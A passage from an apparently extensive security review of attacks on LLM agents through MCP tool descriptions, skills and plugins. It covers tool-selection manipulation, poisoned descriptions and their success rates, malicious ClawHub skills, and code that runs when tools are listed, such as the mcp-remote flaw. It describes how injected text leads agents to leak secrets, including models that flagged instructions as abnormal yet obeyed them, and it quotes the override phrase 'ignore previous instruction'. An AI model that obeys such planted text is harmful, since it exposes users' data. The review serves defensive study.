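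Shortening the list of tools doesn't solve the problem. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that, with no attacker present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93 percent of the time when the list's length varied with the request and 87 percent when it always had five tools. An attacker's tool is less likely to get onto a shorter list, but it faces less competition if it does. In one test with a shortlist of one, ToolHijacker still got its tool chosen for 89 percent of requests.

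### Attraction without instructions

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get agents to pick a malicious tool without injecting instructions. A language model writes a batch of names, descriptions and schemas for the tool, and the attacker measures how often an agent picks each version. The next batch builds on the most successful versions, with extra weight given to those that improved on their predecessors. Agents were particularly likely to pick tools described as having broad coverage.

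They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 in ten simulated workplaces. Each agent held a made-up user's personal details and had instructions not to disclose them. The malicious tool's schema listed those details as inputs, so an agent that called the tool normally disclosed them. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the agent called the malicious tool in 81 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model. The agent usually finished the user's task as well, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

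Without that knowledge, the rate was still 83 percent for Gemma 3 27B but only 23 percent for GPT-4o mini. The optimization also mattered less than it appears from the headline figures, since asking a language model for attractive metadata, with no rounds of improvement, achieved 72 to 90 percent in the informed setting. In the same setting, adding a rule to the agent's standing instructions to reject suspicious tools lowered the optimized attack's rate by less than seven points. Running the tools through MCP left the rate at 81 percent or more.

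In a 2026 follow-up, *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes both a skill and a prompt for users to copy. The attacker puts the same distinctive details about the task in both, so that the model matches the prompt to the skill without being asked to choose it. Across eight models, this raised the skill's selection rate from 15 to 64 percent.

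Human reviewers blocked the material in 3 percent of their judgements, compared with 91 percent for openly steering text. The attack is less practical than the earlier ones because the user must both install the skill and reuse the attacker's prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test what a malicious skill could do once selected. Reviewers would not detect the manipulation by examining each text separately.

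### When does advertising become an attack?

Good documentation also influences which tool a model chooses, so influence alone doesn't show that a description is malicious. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of defects in MCP descriptions, found in experiments that a description's quality affects which of five equivalent servers a model selects. An author who fixes a vague description may therefore draw calls away from a competing server without doing anything wrong.

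The effect of empty praise is harder to judge. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), GPT-4.1 used a tool more than seven times as often as an identical one after a single sentence asserting its effectiveness and priority was added to its description, but that sentence was partly an instruction. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise separately from instructions and checkable facts by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, choose between pairs of tools. Superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of happy users together raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A verifiable specification raised that share no more than one superlative did.

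Praise also led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16 to 51 percent. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, so the models did not ignore the facts entirely.

Whether praise in a tool's description counts as tool poisoning depends on the author's purpose. Praise for a harmless tool that does the job is advertising, even if a rival loses business, but the same words are part of an attack if the tool collects personal data. Praise for a harmless but inadequate tool falls between the two because it leaves the user worse off, though the author may have wanted only customers. A reviewer cannot settle such cases from the description alone, since the answer depends on what the tool does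 and what its author intended.

Search-engine spammers fill pages with likely search terms to rank higher, much as the retrieval part of ToolHijacker imitates likely requests. But someone using a search engine sees several results and decides which to open. An agent may choose a tool and immediately send it the user's data without the user learning that there were alternatives, so the same amount of manipulation can do more harm.

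Honest providers also have a reason to add praise to their tool descriptions. Wang models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if all of them add it, their shares return to where they started. Appeals for restraint are unlikely to work on their own, so registries and hosts would need to address the problem.

### What registries and hosts could forbid

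Two large directories already have rules for tool descriptions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit any text the model can read that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins. They also prohibit promotional or comparative tool names, unverifiable claims, and descriptions that recommend a tool for uses beyond its purpose. Anthropic's directory policy requires narrow, accurate descriptions and forbids software from interfering with Claude's use of other tools. Anthropic's review criteria reject descriptions that promote products and services.

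Reviewers can apply these rules without proving bad intent. Banning unverifiable praise does not harm users, because such praise contains no information about whether the tool fits the task. Banning references to other providers' tools would also catch the most obvious forms of shadowing. However, neither rule covers servers that users connect from outside the directory or would reliably catch the paired texts that Wang and colleagues tested.

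Registries could replace part of the prose with fields for capabilities and limits. In Wang's tests, structured fields without sales text raised nano's rate of choosing the adequate tool from 49 to 88 percent when the tools differed in a numerical limit. Someone would have to verify the fields, and the tests did not cover verification. Labels are another option. US Federal Trade Commission staff advise search engines to separate paid results from ordinary ones. A "Sponsored" label reduced the effect of sales text by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, while a general warning in the agent's instructions affected only one of the five.

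The order of the list also affects which tool a model chooses. With identical descriptions, nano and mini chose the first tool far more often, by about 72 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. Wang recommends randomizing the order, which conflicts with MCP's advice to keep tool lists in a stable order to save costs. A host could give different users different orders and keep each user's order fixed. This would spread the advantage among providers, but each user's choice would still be biased.

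For common tasks, a host could instead let the user choose a default tool, as people do with web browsers. If the host offered the model only the default mail tool when the user wanted to send mail, praise in a tool's description and its position in the list would no longer affect the choice. The tide server's false notice about the relay address would still work, however.

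## How often poisoned descriptions work, and how often they are found

A user's risk from poisoned descriptions depends on how often models follow them and how often attackers publish them. In the most recent tests, models followed them in under 1 percent to about half of runs. Surveys of public MCP servers have found almost no real attacks of this kind. Malicious skills, which also work partly through written instructions, have appeared in the hundreds.

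### A test that ran the tools

The most informative laboratory figures come from Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran their tests in July 2026 and published them in November. Each test connected an agent to an honest server, which offered five tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned metadata. The agent could access a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers sent the agent a harmless request and checked whether it leaked the secret to a web server they controlled.

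Combining the 45 scenarios, 18 models and 12 set-ups (the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface) gave 9,720 tests. Two independent checks looked for harm. One searched the agent's sent tool calls for the secret, the address of the researchers' web server, or an attempt to read the planted file. The other searched that server's log for incoming requests. An attack counted as successful if either check was positive. If a model wrote a malicious call but the framework never sent it, the attack counted as a failure.

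Errors ended 237 tests, and the researchers skipped another 268, mostly because some frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 valid tests, or 22.9 percent. The evidence is stronger for some of these successes than for others.

| Strongest evidence | Tests | Share of valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the researchers' web server | 255 | 2.8% |
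| A request arrived there without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent sent a call that served the attack, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 14.9% |

The test's design explains most of the gap between 22.9 and 2.8 percent. In 1,067 of the 1,371 tests in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. That tool recorded the call and returned a placeholder without sending a web request. In another 290, the agent read the planted file, which creates no network traffic. Only the honest server's two web tools could reach the researchers' web server, so most of these tests could not have produced proof of theft.

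In a real attack, the 1,067 calls would have gone straight to the attacker, who runs the malicious server, though some may have contained only the attacker's address and nothing worth stealing. The 2.8 percent is therefore a minimum rate of theft, while the 22.9 percent measures how often the agent took a step the attacker wanted. About a third of the requests that reached the researchers' web server carried the secret.

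The overall attack success rate is stable. A second run of the whole set differed by 0.1 percentage points and gave the same verdict in 93.5 percent of tests. The rate ranges from 22.4 percent if every error is counted as a failed attack to 24.9 percent if every error is counted as a successful one.

### Why three frameworks differed

Success rates in nine of the twelve set-ups, including OpenAI's plain interface, were between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. The three outliers have mechanical explanations.

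- **AG2 (4.6 percent).** The component that carries out tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The models still wrote the malicious calls, so the low rate says little about their resistance.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6 percent).** This framework refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server had copied an honest tool's name, so 250 tests ended before the model read anything. Without those tests the rate is 25.0 percent, in line with the other frameworks.
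- **smolagents (34.4 percent).** Here the model writes program code instead of filling in a structured call, and it sees each tool as a Python object with a comment attached. Shaikh and Montaruli think this format sidesteps training that taught models to resist attacks in ordinary tool definitions. That is plausible, but smolagents also checks tool calls very little, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

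The other frameworks' results were similar partly because of how the researchers set up the test. Five frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, would have failed or dropped a tool when two tools had the same name, but the researchers' code merged the tool lists beforehand and kept the malicious entry. In ordinary use, some of these frameworks might have blocked some of the same 14 scenarios by accident, as Pydantic AI did.

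The averages also hide differences for individual models. The success rate against a given model typically varied by about 10 points across the nine similar set-ups, but it varied by 36.5 points against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A developer who has already chosen a model may therefore be able to reduce the success rate by changing framework, but the study gives no general ranking of frameworks.

### Which attacks worked

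| Type of attack | Success rate | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding: manipulating the values the model puts in a call | 51.9% | 208 |
| Instructions in the tool description | 27.2% | 5,359 |
| Confused deputy: getting a trusted tool to misuse its authority | 25.7% | 627 |
| Instructions in annotations | 24.3% | 206 |
| Long-context dilution: instructions buried in a long text | 24.2% | 207 |
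| False marks of authority | 3.3% | 210 |
| Instructions in invisible characters | 0.0% | 209 |

Seven other types had rates between 3.8 and 22.5 percent. Four scenarios among these only mentioned a technical channel, such as streamed responses, in the tool description and did not use it. Their rates measure whether models believe a claim about the channel, not whether the channel is safe.

Small differences in the table mean little because the test counts imply that eleven of the fourteen types were tested with only one scenario each, at 216 tests per scenario. The result for parameter binding may reflect either the technique or one unusually effective text. The rate for descriptions is more reliable because it covers 26 scenarios, but success still depended heavily on wording. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0 percent of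 the time, more than twice the average for descriptions.

The study's reliance on published, unadapted attacks, which may have been in some models' training data, limits how far the results carry over to real use. So does its use of single-request tests, which gave the attacker no long conversation to exploit. On the other hand, the tests included no user who might have refused a suspicious call. They also measured only data theft, so an agent that deleted files would not have counted.

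Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested poisoned descriptions on four applications that people use directly: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They tested up to three models in each application, with five runs per combination. Every combination followed at least one of three kinds of poisoned description in at least one run. They present this as evidence that the attacks are feasible; five runs are too few to estimate a success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noted in its reasoning that an instruction looked abnormal but followed it anyway, as Claude Sonnet 5 later did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

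### Earlier tests and what they counted

Before 2026, the most widely cited figures came from *MCPTox*, which reported success rates of up to 72.8 percent. Its test cases use 353 tools from 45 real servers. For each case, the researchers added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine tool list, gave the model the list and a harmless request, and recorded the tool call that the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful if that call was for the harmful action, so they did not need to run it. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but the three groups in its table add up to 1,497, the total that later work uses.

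Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran the tools and judged each attack by its effect on the agent's workspace, for example by checking whether a sensitive file had changed. The overall average success rate of 40.35 percent covers twelve kinds of attack, several of which don't involve descriptions. The most successful kind, at 76.5 percent, used a tool that requested information it didn't need, such as the name of the language model. Instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 20.2 percent of the time on average.

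Li and colleagues reported the highest attack success rate, 84.2 percent. Their automated method for implicit poisoning rewrites a tool description until a trial model follows it. They tested the rewritten descriptions on the 548 MCPTox cases in which a harmless request triggers an unrelated tool call. They counted an attack as successful if the model called the legitimate tool the attacker had chosen.

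| Study | What counts as success | Average for poisoned descriptions | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPTox* | The model writes the harmful call | 36.5% | 72.8% (o1-mini) |
| Zhang and colleagues | The workspace shows the harm after the tools have run | 20.2% | 66.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Li and colleagues | The model calls the tool that the attacker chose | 53.4% | 84.2% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
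| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent sends a call that serves the attack, or a request reaches the researchers | 27.2% | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro, all attacks) |

These figures don't show a trend, because the studies used different models, texts and definitions of success. GPT-4o mini, for example, followed the injected command in 61.8 percent of runs in MCPTox but in only 2.6 percent of Zhang and colleagues' tests of poisoned descriptions. Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition of success may explain part of the gap, but differences in wording probably explain more. Their published example adds a bare command to an honest description, while the MCPTox descriptions also specify when to carry out the command and give a plausible reason for it.

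MCPTox tested the effect of wording by taking commands that an earlier test set, InjecAgent, had placed in tool results and putting them in tool descriptions instead. Against Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, with its reasoning mode on, these commands succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for the descriptions written for MCPTox. Adding stock phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, raised the average success rate by less than three percentage points. Attacks seem to work better when they give a false reason that fits the tool than when they use more forceful commands.

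The 84.2 percent figure needs particular caution. When Li and colleagues reran the original MCPTox texts, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed in 48.2 percent of cases, whereas MCPTox had measured between 1 and 7 percent for the same model and kind of case. The two papers roughly agree on most other models, so the result for o1-mini, whose rate rose from 59.5 to 82.9 percent with optimization, is a safer guide. Across all twelve model settings, the average rose from about 37 to 53 percent. Gains of that size are a reason to treat results from fixed texts, including those of July 2026, as lower bounds on what a persistent attacker could achieve.

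### Are more capable models easier to fool?

MCPTox concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Its main evidence is that turning on reasoning mode in Alibaba's Qwen3 models raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. Li and colleagues found similar increases. Since the underlying model is the same in both modes, this is good evidence that reasoning made these particular models more vulnerable.

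The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, because the attack success rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1 percent at 14 billion, 58.5 percent at 32 billion and 50.6 percent at 235 billion.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that stronger models were more vulnerable. This is partly because they counted an attack as successful only if the model completed it, which a weak model might fail to do because it used tools poorly. GPT-5 was an exception. It completed 84 percent of users' tasks while under attack, but the attacks succeeded 37 percent of the time, slightly below the average for all models.

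The results from July 2026 contradict any simple rule.

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Fable 5: 0.4% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 12.4% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
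| Others | Gemma 3 27B (Google): 4.1%; GLM-5 (Zhipu): 24.3%; Qwen3-Next-80B (Alibaba): 29.8%; Nova Pro (Amazon): 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did better against poisoned descriptions than its older ones, but Mistral's newer models did worse. Anthropic's models also now refuse openly more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate of any model in MCPTox, at under 3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 42 percent of cases in the later study.

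Claude Fable 5's rate covers only 465 of its 540 tests. Most of the excluded tests ended when the provider's content filter stopped the exchange before the model produced any output. The filter prevented the harm in these tests, so counting them as successful attacks would be wrong, and would raise the rate to 13.5 percent. Users of Fable 5 therefore get some of their protection from software outside the model.

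A low success rate can also mean that the model is bad at using tools. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 in 70.9 percent of MCPTox runs but in only 3.6 percent of the later tests, where the rate was identical in all nine of the similar set-ups. Gemma 3's rate didn't vary across those set-ups either. Perhaps these models seldom made the tool calls that the test required. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model did its job without an attack, so their data can't distinguish resistance to attacks from failure to do the job.

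Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences between developers mainly to how much each invests in safety training. They had no access to that training, but the pattern fits their explanation. A capable model is better at finding a file, reading it and sending it somewhere, so it is more dangerous when it obeys an attacker. Whether it obeys seems to depend on what its developer trained it to refuse. MCPTox's conclusion was reasonable for many models of 2025, but it does not hold in general.

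### Poisoned descriptions in public registries

Li and Gao collected 67,057 server entries from six public registries in the summer of 2025. For the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere, they extracted the tools and searched their descriptions for two signs of poisoning: variations on "ignore previous instruction", and labels meant to catch a model's attention. The search flagged 18 servers.

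Li and Gao checked the 18 by hand and describe none of them as a real attack. Most were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Another five had descriptions that told the model to use a second tool, apparently without malicious intent. For instance, one email tool's description told the model to remove messages from the inbox after dealing with them. Such a reference is risky if another server has a tool with the same name as the second tool. When two tools had the same name in Li and Gao's tests, Cursor always ran the one that came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other.

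Li and Gao found more weaknesses that attackers could exploit than actual attacks. The registries still listed 212 servers whose maintainers had deleted their GitHub accounts, leaving the account names free for anyone to claim. Another 304 entries relied on redirects from old account names that were also free. An attacker who claimed any of these names could publish a poisoned server under a trusted listing. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had published by mistake, five of which were still valid. They did not report that anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

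In a newer survey, *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. A scan of their tool descriptions found no overt signs of poisoning, such as orders to hide something from the user or to read password files first. If the scan missed nothing, the true share of poisoned servers would be at most 0.027 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

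That upper limit is too low. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so the sample size should be 4,238, which raises the limit to about 0.09 percent. Even this figure assumes that the scanner caught every poisoned description it read, whereas a simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built rejected only 20 of their own 45 scenarios. Kraishan also examined published code without contacting live servers, so he would have missed any remote server that sends its users different descriptions. The survey still shows that crude poisoning, like that in the arithmetic demonstration, is rare in the official registry.

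Kraishan's results for other weaknesses show why scanner alerts are poor evidence. The scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands through a program's inputs. Only 7 of the 42 alerts sampled and checked by hand were real. Correcting for false alerts lowers the estimated share of affected servers from 1.06 to 0.18 percent.

These surveys count servers, not users. One poisoned server with many users could do more harm than a hundred that nobody installs. The median server in Kraishan's sample has only one star, which GitHub users give to projects they like. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects in six markets as abandoned or low-value. The surveys also leave out servers that attackers send directly to a chosen victim.

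### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Real attacks are much easier to find among skills. ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. In early 2026 the security firm Koi exposed a campaign called ClawHavoc, whose operators copied the names of popular skills and inflated the download counts of their own. The malicious skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

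Counts of the malicious skills in the campaign vary. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi found 341 among the 2,857 skills it audited and later raised the figure to 824 as the marketplace grew. By 5 February, the security firm Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that Cisco put the total in March at over 800, roughly a fifth of the marketplace.

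Differences in date and method probably explain much of this disagreement. Attackers can also republish the same skill under new names, so the number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the number of attackers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counts such copies separately. Its total is also incomplete because the researchers did not have time to review every alert.

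Two larger scans report alerts and confirmed cases separately. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined all the skills on ClawHub on one day in April 2026 and confirmed cases by running skills and reviewing them manually. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, including ClawHub, and relied on manual review.

| Scan | Skills examined | Alerts | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 |
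| *MalSkills* | A collection named Wild-Skills-150K | 620 | 400 |

In the ClawHub scan, only about one in four alerts was a confirmed attack, so counting alerts would have overstated the problem about fourfold. The 627 confirmed cases make up 0.9 percent of the marketplace, far below the shares that Koi and Cisco reported earlier in the year. Two publishers uploaded 88 percent of them, so the percentage depends heavily on what a few people uploaded and when the marketplace removed it. By mid-July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. *SKILLLITE* cites a broader scan of 98,380 skills from public registries, which confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent.

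Removing a malicious skill doesn't protect people who have already installed it, and the registries' own checks miss some. Three of the registries in *MalSkills* had security screening, and the researchers found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in them. In these studies, "confirmed" means that a skill was malicious, not that anybody lost data to it.

These skills also work differently from most of the attacks in laboratory scenarios. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 percent offered to do something useful but claimed that the user or agent first had to install another program, which was fake. The written instructions were bait, and most of the damage came from ordinary malware. A few skills attacked the model more directly, including two that tried to redefine the agent's identity and goals. The ClawHub counts are therefore good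 evidence that criminals use agent marketplaces, but weaker evidence that they rely on models obeying hidden text.

### When the description is clean

The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. In September 2025 Koi reported that an update had added a line of code that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The tool still worked as described, and its description contained no poisoned text, so the case counts as a malicious MCP package but not as a poisoned description.

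Han tested agents with a tool described as reporting a computer's load and disk usage. Its code instead fetched commands from the attacker, ran them and sent back the output. When the tool carried no warning, agents failed to refuse it in 90.6 percent of runs. A scanner that read only the description would also have passed the tool.

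## Code that runs when tools are discovered or listed

The tool in Han's tests did damage only after an agent called it, but other attacks succeed before any call. In execution on enumeration, a host or another program, such as a scanner, triggers third-party code by checking which tools, plugins or skills exist. The model takes no part in this, so success rates from model tests don't measure the risk.

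| What the program is doing | What can run | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a local server to get its tool list | The server's launch command | Local servers work this way |
| Importing a plugin to see what it registers | The plugin's code | The plugin system works this way; OpenClaw also lacked a trust check |
| Preparing a skill's text for the model | Commands embedded in the text | Claude Code offers this as a feature |
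| Opening a remote server's sign-in page | A command hidden in the page's address | The connecting program, mcp-remote, had a bug |
| Showing an icon or following a schema reference | A network request, or a script in a carelessly built client | Clients differ in how they handle listings |

### Starting a server to ask for its tools

A host must run a local server's launch command, which specifies a program and its arguments, before it can request the tool list. The July 2026 revision left this order unchanged because only a running process can answer `tools/list` or `server/discover`.

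The command doesn't have to start a server. In *Execute First, Ask Never*, Santilli describes a configuration entry that he named to look like a project's analytics server. Its command sent the computer's name, the user's name and the current folder to a test address, then exited with an error. The program that launched it reported only that the server could not start. Most users would take that message to mean that nothing had happened, although the data had already been sent.

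Restricting which programs a configuration may launch gives limited protection. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 27 — MCP Scan CLI*, the guide to a scanner for MCP configurations, an allowlist controls which interpreter runs but not the arguments passed to it. Python and Node both accept program code as an argument, so an attacker can use either one to run arbitrary code if it is allowed.

The scanner also restricts environment variables and the working folder, which a reviewer could easily overlook. Either can let an entry with a familiar program and harmless arguments run an attacker's code. The scanner blocks entries that set certain variables, such as `PATH`, which determines where the system looks for programs. It also refuses to start a server in a folder set by the configuration unless the user allows it, because the interpreter may load files from that folder as it starts.

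### A scanner that ran the commands it was checking

Santilli's entry was a test of snyk-agent-scan, a tool from the security company Snyk that checks MCP configurations for threats. A user who downloads a project might scan its configuration before letting an agent load it. Version 0.4.3 of the scanner started every local server in the file to get its tool descriptions, so scanning a malicious configuration was enough to set off the attack. The scanner did not show the commands or ask for consent, and it hid the servers' output by default.

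Santilli, who had worked at Snyk for four years, reported this on 28 February 2026. Snyk reproduced the behaviour on 9 April, then closed the report as an accepted risk on 15 April and awarded a $100 bounty. The company compared the scanner to its main command-line tool, which also runs code from the projects it examines.

Santilli replied that the main tool has to run build software to identify a project's dependencies, whereas people use the agent scanner to decide whether a configuration is safe to run. Snyk reopened the report the next day and by that evening had promised to ask before running anything, show the servers' output and document the risk.

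Neither side disputed that a local server must run before it can list its tools, but they disagreed about what the scanner should do by default. Snyk's first answer was defensible for servers the user has already installed, because the host runs the same commands whenever it starts and a scan adds little danger. But if the user has just downloaded the file, the scan may be the first time its commands run. Santilli's objection is right in that case, which is also when a scan would be most useful.

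Santilli found a second problem when he ran the scanner without naming a file. The scanner found Cursor's configuration on his machine, started the servers listed there and sent their tool descriptions to Snyk's analysis service, all without prompting him. He inferred the transmission from a "too many requests" error that the service returned.

Snyk has since changed the defaults. Its documentation for version 0.4.16 mentions no consent prompt and still lists hidden output as the default. Snyk says that in version 0.5.0, an interactive scan shows the command for each local server and asks for a yes or no before starting the server. The servers' error messages also appear on screen.

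By November 2026 the prompt also covered remote servers, according to TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, which reproduces the scanner's documentation. Unattended background scans contact remote servers without a prompt, but start local servers only if an administrator has set an option whose name begins with "dangerously". The scanner still sends tool descriptions and skill text to Snyk for analysis, after removing secrets.

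The prompt is an improvement, but it asks users to judge a command that they may have wanted the scanner to judge. Santilli's test command looked suspicious to anyone who could read it, but a harmful command could look harmless if it started an ordinary-looking package with the harmful code inside. Snyk advises users to scan untrusted configurations in a sandbox, which protects them even if they misread the command.

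### Importing a plugin to see what it registers

OpenClaw, the agent whose skill marketplace the ClawHavoc campaign targeted, also supports plugins, which can add tools, chat channels and background services. A native OpenClaw plugin consists of a manifest and a code module that OpenClaw runs inside its own process, so the plugin has the same access as OpenClaw. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (3 March 2026) states that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code.

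The current loading sequence, according to OpenClaw's *Plugins* documentation, is as follows.

1. OpenClaw looks for plugins in the paths that the user has configured, then in the current project folder (the workspace), then in the user's own OpenClaw folder, and finally among the plugins shipped with the program. If it finds the same plugin twice, it uses the first one.
2. It imports the module of each plugin that the settings allow. Importing a module runs any statements that stand outside its functions.
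3. It calls the plugin's `register` function, which adds the plugin's tools to a registry.
4. It builds the agent's tool list from the registry.

The plugin's code thus runs twice, at import and at registration, before the agent has a list of tools to choose from.

Until March 2026, OpenClaw loaded plugins from the workspace without the user's approval. According to GCVE's *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR* (2026), an attacker could put a plugin in a code repository's `.openclaw/extensions/` folder and wait for somebody to copy the repository and start OpenClaw there. The plugin then ran with the permissions of that person's account, even if they didn't know it was there.

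The flaw affected every version of OpenClaw up to 2026.3.11. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.12* credits it to a researcher using the name lintsinghua. OpenClaw published the advisory on 13 March, and the flaw later received the identifier CVE-2026-32920. Both main severity ratings are high. GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026) gives 8.1 out of 10 and assumes that the user has to do something, while OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) gives 8.6 and assumes no interaction. The user did have to start OpenClaw in the folder, but users would be unlikely to think of that as agreeing to run a stranger's plugin.

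Version 2026.3.12 fixed the flaw by turning workspace plugins off by default and requiring the user to trust them explicitly before OpenClaw loads them. However, OpenClaw may still have to run a plugin to learn what it offers.

OpenClaw now passes each plugin the reason it is being loaded. In "discovery" mode, the plugin should describe its abilities without opening connections or starting background work. OpenClaw describes this mode as "non-activating, not import-free" because it may still import the module. The plugin's author also has to write the check that skips connections and background work, and a malicious author would leave it out. The mode prevents accidents with honest plugins, but keeping out malicious ones depends on the user deciding which plugins to trust.

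OffSeq's *GHSA-7m8v-vm4p-2vf4* describes a related flaw, discovered later, that let OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.22 load untrusted workspace plugins during setup, when the program looks for plugins that need configuring. The first fix had evidently not covered this path. A program that imports plugins for several reasons should therefore put the trust check in the code that performs the import, because it is easy to forget a check in one of the places that request it.

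### Commands inside a skill's text

Claude Code lets skill authors embed shell commands in a skill's text, a feature Anthropic calls dynamic context. When somebody uses the skill, Claude Code runs the commands, replaces each with its output and gives the resulting text to the model. For example, a skill for summarizing a proposed code change can include the change itself, so the model doesn't have to fetch it.

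The commands run only after the model or the user picks the skill, which is one step later than enumeration. They still run before the model reads the skill's instructions, so the model can't reject the commands.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) tested what difference this makes. The researchers started from Clawsights, a published skill they considered malicious, which offers to rank people by how much they use Claude Code. Its instructions tell the model to get the user's GitHub access token, which may give access to private code, and upload it with a usage report. The researchers changed the upload address to one they controlled and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which described the theft and refused.

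The researchers then moved the token theft into dynamic context commands. This time Claude Code uploaded the token while preparing the text. The model read the result and replied that it would not execute the skill, but the commands had already run. A user who saw only that reply would have believed the attack had failed.

The test covers one skill in one product, but a better model would not have changed the result, because it follows from the order in which Claude Code performs its steps. The model's refusal in the first test was less dependable. When Datadog repeated the experiment with Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the skill in test after test without identifying the theft.

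Skills can also be loaded in ways that a user may not think of as installation. Claude Code loads them from a project's `.claude/skills/` folder once the user trusts the project, and from `.claude/skills/` folders in its subfolders when the user works there. It also loads them from an outside folder that the user has added to give the agent more files to read. A user who checks only their personal skills folder and the one at the top of the project would miss the skills in subfolders and added folders.

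Organizations can turn off the commands with the `disableSkillShellExecution` setting, which covers skills from users, projects, plugins and added folders. Skills that rely on live data then become less useful. The model can still propose the same commands after reading the text, but either the model or the host's permission checks can then stop them.

### A sign-in address that became a command

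A remote server's code runs on somebody else's machine, so listing its tools should be safer. But the host still has to process what the server sends, and in 2025 a flaw in how one popular program did this allowed a remote server to run commands on the user's computer.

The program mcp-remote relays messages between a remote server and a host that supports only local servers. Many hosts needed it at the time. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how an attack worked on Windows.

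1. The host started mcp-remote with the address of the attacker's server.
2. The server replied that the user had to sign in.
3. The client asked where the sign-in page was, and the server supplied an address that contained a command.
4. To open the page in a browser, mcp-remote passed the address to a widely used software library.
5. The library put the address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line program. PowerShell evaluates certain expressions that it finds inside text, so it ran the attacker's command.

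All this happened before the host could request a tool list, so the user saw no tool descriptions, and a scanner that reads them would have had nothing to examine.

The address had to pass a check that it was a valid URL, which encodes spaces and so limits what a command can do. JFrog found a form of URL that avoided the encoding and gained full control of the command on Windows. On macOS and Linux, the library did not use a shell, and an attacker could start programs but had limited control over their inputs.

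The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity rating of 9.6 out of 10 and affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. If the user connected over unencrypted HTTP, an attacker who did not run the server could still supply the malicious address by intercepting traffic on the local network.

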